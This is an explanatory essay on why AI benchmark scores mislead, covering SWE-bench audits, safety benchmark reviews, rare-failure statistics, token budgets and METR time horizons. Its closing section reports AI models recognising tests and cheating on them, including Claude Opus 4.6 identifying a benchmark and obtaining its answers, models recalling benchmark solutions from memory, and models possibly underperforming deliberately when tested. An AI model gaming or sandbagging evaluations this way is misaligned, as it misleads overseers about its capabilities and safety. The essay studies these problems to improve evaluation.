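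Defenders of benchmarks agree that they influence research. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson credits ImageNet and similar tests with starting the deep learning revolution. He recalls that many researchers were prejudiced against the method until striking results on a familiar benchmark changed their minds, which he thinks might otherwise have taken many more years. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the scores people follow are good ones.

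### SWE-bench Verified

Software engineering has the best-documented recent case of an influential score that went wrong. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the description of a real bug and the program's code from before the fix. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, which passes if it satisfies tests for the fix without breaking anything that worked before. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard feature of model announcements.

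OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

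In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

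The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit could have missed others because it covered only tasks that were hard for o3. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. By OpenAI's figure, a model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. A team working to push the score much higher would mostly be teaching its model to guess what the faulty tests check for.

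Models could also pass by remembering the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly when the software's developers had added it. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points such memories added to any model's score.

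Contamination makes models look better at programming than they are, while tests that reject correct answers make them look worse. Underestimating them can matter for safety, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its framework for dangerous capabilities.

A sound test may still leave out much of what programmers want. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a program, reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without knowing who or what had written each patch.

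Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them human patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to correct for this, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and models' scores averaged 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

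METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its successors may do better. METR also found weak evidence that approval by maintainers was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at their release.

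The study also contains some evidence against misdirection. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which doesn't raise scores on the automatic tests. Anthropic's models also did much better on quality than GPT-5. Evidently, at least one developer improved something else despite the popularity of the test score.

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation because an audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It could pass them because some of the tests were too lenient and others required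 details that a model might guess or remember.

OpenAI warns that faulty evaluations can affect research priorities and safety decisions, but it doesn't name a project that these two benchmarks misdirected. The audits show that the scores were misleading, and it is reasonable to infer that some engineers wasted time on them.

### Misdirection in safety research

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accuse security researchers of working on the wrong problem. An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog by changing the pixels so slightly that nobody notices. More than fifty papers proposed defences against such changes, and nearly all used the same rules. The attacker receives an image *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for a change *δ* that does the most damage:

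maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *L* measures how wrong the classifier is, ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. A defence scores well if the classifier still makes few mistakes.

Real attackers rarely need to keep their changes undetectable. In many papers, researchers worried that someone could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by altering the sign very slightly, but an attacker could just knock the sign over or put a bag over it. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the picture to avoid detection, and their viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change and couldn't find a convincing one.

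The formula is also a poor measure of what people notice. If an image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible change in pixel values, yet a viewer would hardly see a difference.

Defending a classifier against tiny changes to its input can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a car that resists tiny changes if it recognises ordinary stop signs less well. A defender of this research could say that a classifier has little hope against large changes if it can't handle tiny ones, but that doesn't remove the loss of accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues object to papers that promise security, not to studying tiny changes for other reasons, such as understanding how classifiers work. Their objection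 holds whatever the researchers would otherwise have done.

Tests of chatbots have since moved closer to real attacks. Someone who wants bomb instructions can type anything, so jailbreak tests use elaborate prompts as well as blunt ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) counts 13 jailbreak datasets since August 2023. It reviews 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, 59 of which appeared in 2024.

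The review suggests that many safety researchers may have built tests that no major developer ran, which is a different problem from the one Koch and colleagues found elsewhere. Model developers and popular benchmark collections used only a small fraction of the 144 datasets, and each made its own selection, so researchers are very unlikely to have been chasing one dominant safety score. Shared collections such as HELM Safety have helped since then, but most of the benchmarks in developers' 2025 announcements still appeared in only one company's announcements.

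Convenience may also influence what the datasets cover. Röttger and colleagues found that 78.5% were entirely in English and very few contained natural conversations with a chatbot. Only six provided examples of good behaviour for training models, while 112 were for evaluation. That imbalance may be reasonable, since developers can train models with private data and outsiders may be more useful as testers. Safetywashing could also draw money meant for safety into work on general capability.

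### The case for rankings

Defenders of benchmarks can admit that many scores are wrong but argue that researchers mainly need to know which method is better. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

Researchers who keep designing new models in response to scores on one test set can end up fitting its peculiarities. Dehghani and colleagues cite a theoretical result that test scores may no longer indicate quality once people have tried many more models than the test has items. They also cite several studies, including work by Recht and colleagues, that found much less of this problem in practice than theory suggests. One of these studies looked at machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle and found no significant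 problem in those involving classification.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes benchmarks as central to recent progress in deep learning and explains how researchers use them to rank algorithms. Hardt has since argued that a benchmark can rank models well even when its absolute scores are misleading.

Suppose every model's true accuracy is 12 points below its score. A team that always builds on the higher-scoring of two methods will make the same choices as a team that knows the true figures. This holds even if the error varies between models, as long as better models get higher scores.

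A benchmark that ranks chatbots correctly isn't enough for deciding which to release, because even the safest of ten may be too dangerous. A release threshold depends on the absolute score. If a company requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests on a benchmark, and the benchmark overstates that rate by 12 points, a chatbot that just passes will answer 17% of harmful requests.

Recht and colleagues' result is also limited as a defence of research priorities. Their new test showed that researchers hadn't merely learned the quirks of the old images. But because it used the same kind of photographs and the same task, it couldn't show that naming objects in photographs was the right problem to work on. When Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks instead of the test items, the rankings changed considerably. In Chatbot Arena, Llama 4's emoticons may have distorted the ranking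 itself.

The defence is stronger if people notice bad benchmarks quickly. OpenAI told others to stop using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after creating it, and gave up on SWE-Bench Pro later in 2026. AI is making benchmarks easier to audit. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, a process that relied heavily on AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249.

Programmers also complain when a tool writes bad code. METR found in 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This finding was a warning from outside the benchmark, months before OpenAI stopped using the score.

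Safety researchers often have no such warning. If a chatbot's safeguards would fail against a skilled terrorist, nobody will complain until one tries to get past them. Established tests are also hard to replace. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks, only a small minority of which came into wide use. So correction is probably too slow in some parts of safety research, even if it works fairly well for programming tools.

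### Comparing research with what might have been

The best evidence of misdirection comes from comparing research with its stated goal. The papers on tiny image changes were meant to improve security against attackers, but attackers had no reason to keep their changes tiny. The medical benchmarks left out what doctors most wanted. Even in these cases, we can only infer that the researchers would otherwise have done better work.

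Claims about the direction of AI as a whole depend much more on guesswork. Eriksson and colleagues describe an argument by Koch and Peterson that several older methods, including support vector machines, faded after about 2014 partly because benchmarks favoured methods that improve with scale. But researchers might have abandoned the older methods anyway because deep learning worked better. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same people, money and computers could have achieved with a different class of models, but they have no way to calculate it.

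*Position* (2026) proposes that researchers should value ideas, and experiments designed to test them, above small gains on a leaderboard. That would weaken the incentive to pursue higher scores, but reviewers can misjudge which ideas are promising. Benchmarks became popular partly because researchers could use them to show that an unfashionable method worked, as they did with deep learning on ImageNet.

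Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, offers a rough comparison because it has no dominant benchmark. Researchers there have more freedom to choose their own tests, and Dehghani and colleagues found that this lets researchers pick datasets and settings that favour their own methods. Recording what coding teams worked on before and after their companies stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified would measure misdirection more directly.

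## Why a good test result may not predict safety in use

A company that never trains on a test, and never picks a version for its score, can still draw the wrong conclusion from a good result. Suppose the developer's chatbot now refuses all 100 of her dangerous requests. The harm it does after release depends on much that her test doesn't measure:

expected harm = Σ *N* × *qᵢ* × *fᵢ* × *sᵢ*

The sum runs over the kinds of request people make. *N* is the total number of requests, *qᵢ* is the share that are of kind *i*, *fᵢ* is how often the chatbot fails on them, and *sᵢ* is the average harm per failure. Safety engineers have long estimated risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar calculation for AI.

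The developer's test estimates only *f*, and only for the kinds of request she thought of. Even that estimate can be wrong if she ran too few trials to see rare failures or if real users behave differently than she assumed in her test. When the danger lies in what a model can do, the test also needs to bring out its full ability.

### The requests people send

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them, or 81%, test only for risks that researchers already understand, usually with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 look for new versions of those risks, for example by having a program rewrite jailbreak prompts until one works. Five concern familiar machine learning problems that safety testers tend to overlook, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

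The 81% measures where researchers put their effort, not how much danger the tests miss. Familiar risks may well cause most of the harm, and a test of bomb-making requests doesn't have to discover anything new to be useful. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as showing a trend. Still, a familiar risk can go untested, as sycophancy did before the GPT-4o update.

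A benchmark may cover the right kinds of request and still have them in the wrong proportions. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind by how common that kind is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The result estimates the share of all user requests that are harmful ones of that kind and that the model will answer. The example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

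| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula. When recomputed, sexual content is about six times as frequent as violence, not a tenth as frequent. The paper's appendix may explain the mistake. It swaps the two refusal rates, giving 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, which produces results of 0.0115 and 0.0012. Sexual content is much more frequent than violence with either set of rates.

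The corrected figures support the main point better than the printed ones. The chatbot refuses each of the four kinds of request at least 80% of the time, but the estimated frequency of failure varies among them by a factor of several hundred or more.

Yu and colleagues write that this weighting preserves the ranking of models, but their appendix contains counterexamples. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% across the four kinds of request, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models refused 83%. But Llama refused more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. The weighted figures add up to about 20 answered requests per thousand for Opus and 14 for Llama, so Opus does worse despite its higher average refusal rate.

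The models are from 2024, and the numbers are only an illustration. WildChat's users may differ from other chatbot users. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests about sex or violence as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, which are probably more extreme. People also learn what a chatbot will answer, so prevalence can change after release.

### How much harm a failure does

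Writing an explicit story for an adult does much less harm than helping someone plan an attack, but weighting by frequency makes sexual content look like Claude 3 Haiku's biggest problem.

Most safety benchmarks don't distinguish minor failures from severe ones. In Yu and colleagues' review, 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 graded how severe a failure was, and only 14 of those justified their grades, for instance by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 used the researchers' own judgement or a language model's ratings, or gave no reason.

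Harm grades can mislead if nobody specifies how much worse each grade is than the one below it. Suppose one chatbot gives ten answers of grade 2 on a five-point scale of harm, and another gives four answers of grade 5. Both chatbots' grades add up to 20. But if each grade is ten times as bad as the one below it, the second chatbot does 400 times as much harm.

Yu and colleagues test their approach on copyright because financial losses are easier to add up than injuries. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests a day, or 3.65 million requests a year in total. They assume that 1% of these requests use a jailbreak to try to extract copyrighted text, that 0.6% of those attempts succeed against the model (GPT-4 Turbo), and that 0.2% of the successful attempts lead to a lawsuit or payment. This gives about 0.44 payouts a year. With a typical American award of $31,591,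 the expected loss is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

The 1% is the share of all jailbreak attempts, most of which have nothing to do with copyright, so using it probably makes the estimate too high. Using $31,591 as the award makes the estimate too low. Awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions, and $31,591 is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, a few very large ones raise the average to about thirteen times that amount, which brings the expected loss to nearly $180,000 a year.

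If a few severe failures cause most of the physical harm from a chatbot, a developer who knows only how often it fails knows very little about the risk.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to one in every 100,000 requests of a certain kind. If a developer tests it on 1,000 such requests, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 1% (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the developer will almost certainly report a perfect score. If 1.2 billion people each make one such request, the chatbot will give dangerous advice about 12,000 times.

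Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for working out how much a perfect score rules out. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The developer's model refused in all 100 trials, so she can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that limit would fall to about 0.3%. To lower it to one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

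The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that she drew them at random from the requests people will send. If her 1,000 requests are 100 questions, each worded ten ways, and the chatbot treats all ten wordings of a question alike, she has only 100 independent trials and the limit is 3% again.

One way to describe very reliable systems is to count the nines in their success rate. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure ability gives the formula −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance of success. A chatbot that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests scores 3, and one that refuses 99.999% scores 5. The second is a hundred times less likely to fail, but both will usually get full marks on a test of 100 items. Harder items would help tell them apart, and three of the four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety are already too easy for current models.

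Testers can find rare faults with far fewer trials if they know where to look. Suppose a one-in-100,000 fault occurs mostly in long role-plays in Hindi, where the chatbot fails 1% of the time. A tester who runs 300 of those role-plays has a 95% chance of seeing the fault, while one who hasn't thought of Hindi role-plays may need hundreds of thousands of trials.

Attackers also look for weak spots, and they can keep trying. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of safety against determined attackers. The results of any comparison of safeguards, such as the one the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, depend on how hard the testers try to get past them.

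Yu and colleagues would treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and add a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a structure to hold more than its expected load. This makes sense when the risk comes from attackers, but not in general, because a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests will produce many more failures per request than ordinary conversations, most of which contain no such requests.

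Total harm depends as much on the number of users as on the failure rate. Yu and colleagues also tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimate of total potential harm was 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because they assumed that ChatGPT has 59% of the teenage users and Claude 3%. Per conversation, the estimate was somewhat lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first might want the total, but the figure per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

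### What happens when people use the system

Before chatbots, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the company that sells it, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5.

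*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was only 0.63. At the alert level studied, the program missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Just 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study covered a single hospital system, and the program may have worked better elsewhere. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures could not have known how well the program would work for its own patients.

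The sepsis program did worse on new patients than on the company's own test. A chatbot can also do worse than it did in testing because of how people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical situation, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

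When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always use the model's correct suggestions.

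The participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, but a score on medical questions wouldn't show whether they are. The researchers also found that simulated patients, played by language models, didn't predict how real people would do, so a company can't safely replace the trial with a cheaper one in which one chatbot talks to another.

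Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 send a model one isolated message at a time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that such tests miss dangers that build up slowly. An attacker can split a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps and use each refusal as a hint about what to ask next. If a chatbot has a memory, something false or malicious that it stores today may affect its answers next month, when nobody remembers where it came from. The paper offers a framework but no new data, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen.

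People can also make a model less dangerous than its scores suggest. Language models in mid-2025 did well on written biology tests, which led to fears that they could help novices make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, on tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material.

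Only 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was far from statistically significant. A written test can't show whether someone has steady hands, notices contamination or knows which of a chatbot's suggestions to ignore.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially. The models are also well over a year old, and the trial tested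 beginners, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

In both the Oxford trial and the biology trial, people achieved less with a model than its knowledge would suggest. A good score therefore overstates how safe a model is in the clinic and how dangerous it is in the hands of someone trying to build a weapon.

### Tests that stop too early

Tests of dangerous capabilities can also make models look weaker than they are. An AI agent, a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser, needs time to try things and correct its mistakes. Testers usually limit the number of tokens (pieces of text, often a little shorter than a word) that it can read and write, and most tests record a failure when the agent runs out.

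METR treats a score as a function of spending to show when the test budget matters. A single figure at a reasonable budget is enough if the score levels off early, but if the score is still rising when the test stops, the figure reflects the tester's budget as much as the model.

In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens that models could use on tests of hacking, programming, mathematics and health. About 8% of its narrow hacking problems could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

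Raising the token budget also makes AI seem to improve faster. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. For the best current models, it was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If task length appeared to double every four months at the lower budget, it would double every two and a half months at the higher one.

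The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need, *h*. The tokens required rose roughly as *h*ᵝ, with *β* between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety.

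Extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can see whether an attack succeeded. Newer models did better overall than their predecessors, but worse on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

Tests with small token budgets are fair for estimating what typical users will do, since few people will spend 50 million tokens on one task. But a criminal group or a government might spend far more if the target is valuable enough. Tokens also keep getting cheaper, so a capability that is too expensive for most attackers at release may be affordable a year later.

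Testers also have limited budgets. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while companies leave less time for testing before release. It introduces a program that stops a test early where the result is already precise and continues where it is uncertain. This reduces the cost of large tests but does not eliminate it.

Besides allowing more tokens, testers can raise a capability score by giving the model good instructions and suitable tools, or by testing a version without safeguards. If the model has recognised the test and is deliberately doing worse, preventing this can also raise the score. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard to elicit the capability as a serious attacker would.

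### When the tasks run out

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure capability in units that mean something outside a test. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR timed people on software tasks, had models try the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

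With a horizon of 4 hours and *β* equal to 1, a model would complete an 8-hour task 27% of the time and a 1-hour task 88% of the time. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about an hour and a half or less, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone trying to break into a bank's computers, because they can try again, but it would be too low for the bank to use the same agent to run its payments.

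The curve is informative only if the test includes tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, the collection had too few hard tasks to measure a new model precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than 8 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

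Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. There were so few long tasks that a little luck on any of them changes the estimate a lot, and METR had guessed how long some of them would take a person because nobody had done them. A company trying to show that its model couldn't yet carry out a week-long project on its own would have learned almost nothing from this result, since 66 hours is more than a working week.

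METR has since added much harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November on how public models perform. Horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. At that pace, the best model a year from now would have a horizon eight times as long as today's best, and METR would need another set of tasks to measure it. Each new set is expensive because skilled people have to spend days on every task to find out how long it takes.

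The horizons depend a good deal on how analysts treat those human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried, but the horizons changed much more. If METR timed people who were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 10 hours might be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

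A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used item response theory on results from 26 models to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety team that extrapolated from the early progress could have expected the later progress too soon.

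Tasks with checkable answers may also be easier for AI than most work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

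OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculates that when models have to succeed 80% of the time, time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios are weaker evidence against METR's work than they seem. Other people extrapolated the longer horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and OpenAI and Google each measured their own mix of tasks. Work inside a company also often depends on knowing colleagues, old decisions and unwritten rules, so an outsider would find it hard too. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 24-hour horizon, for example, could replace an employee for three working days.

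A long time horizon on METR's software problems is a stronger warning about some kinds of misuse than others. Breaking into a computer system has a clear goal and quick feedback, much like those problems, so a long horizon is a serious warning there. Running a secret weapons programme takes far more judgement and physical work, so the same result is much weaker evidence that a model could manage it.

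## Models that recognise or cheat on tests

A model can also make a test misleading through its own behaviour. The developer's chatbot might refuse her 100 dangerous requests because they look like a safety test, then answer similar requests from the public. This requires evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use.

A model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting faults in a test or breaking its rules, for instance by finding the official answer and submitting it as its own. It can do this without suspecting a test, since it may take similar shortcuts in ordinary work. Cheating is mainly a problem for tests of capability, because a pass no longer shows that the model could do the task, whereas recognising a test mainly affects tests of propensity, since a model may choose differently if it suspects one.

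A model that recognises a test sometimes goes on to cheat on it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey of recent cases, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then obtained the answers.

### How awareness could distort a safety score

The argument that awareness makes models look safer than they are has three premises:

1. Models can tell tests from real use.
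2. They behave differently when they suspect a test.
3. The difference makes them look safer.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *t* of actual tests and a share *f* of real conversations. It gives harmful answers at a rate *a* when it suspects a test and *b* when it doesn't. If the requests are otherwise alike, then

harm rate in use − harm rate in tests = (*t* − *f*)(*b* − *a*)

A model might classify 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as likely tests. If it never gives harmful answers in those cases but does so 10% of the time otherwise, testers would measure a harm rate of 2%, while users would get harmful answers 8% of the time.

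A model that always recognises tests but behaves the same way regardless produces no gap. The gap can also be negative. If a model acts less cautiously when it suspects a test, perhaps because simulated actions have no real consequences, testers will think it more dangerous than it is.

### Telling tests from use

Researchers usually measure awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They score the answers with the AUROC, the same measure as the sepsis program's AUC, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

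Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried this on 37 open models with 500 chat transcripts, and 24 of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into one that follows requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models, while a tenfold increase in size raised them by only about 0.07.

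Much of this apparent awareness was a response to format. Benchmark items often look like exam questions and real requests rarely do, so a model can score well at telling them apart without identifying the purpose of the conversation. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a set of 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test items looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

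A model that relies on format can still recognise most tests as long as testers keep using that format. Changing it may be an easy way to disguise a test, but it might leave other clues. On another set of questions, rewording the prompts made some models much worse at saying whether they were in a test. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity still separated test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The models apparently had information that they didn't use in their answers.

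Leading commercial models can also tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a project of the research programme LASR Labs with staff from AISI, tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A question worded in a way that works well for one model can work badly for another, so the researchers put together 20 questions, four from an earlier study, and used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination of up to five for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

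These figures aren't comparable with the human score of 0.819, which came from different transcripts. They also depend on which model is in the transcripts. In a side experiment, all six models tested rated real conversations with Claude as more realistic than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. Which model was in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, although it should have explained none.

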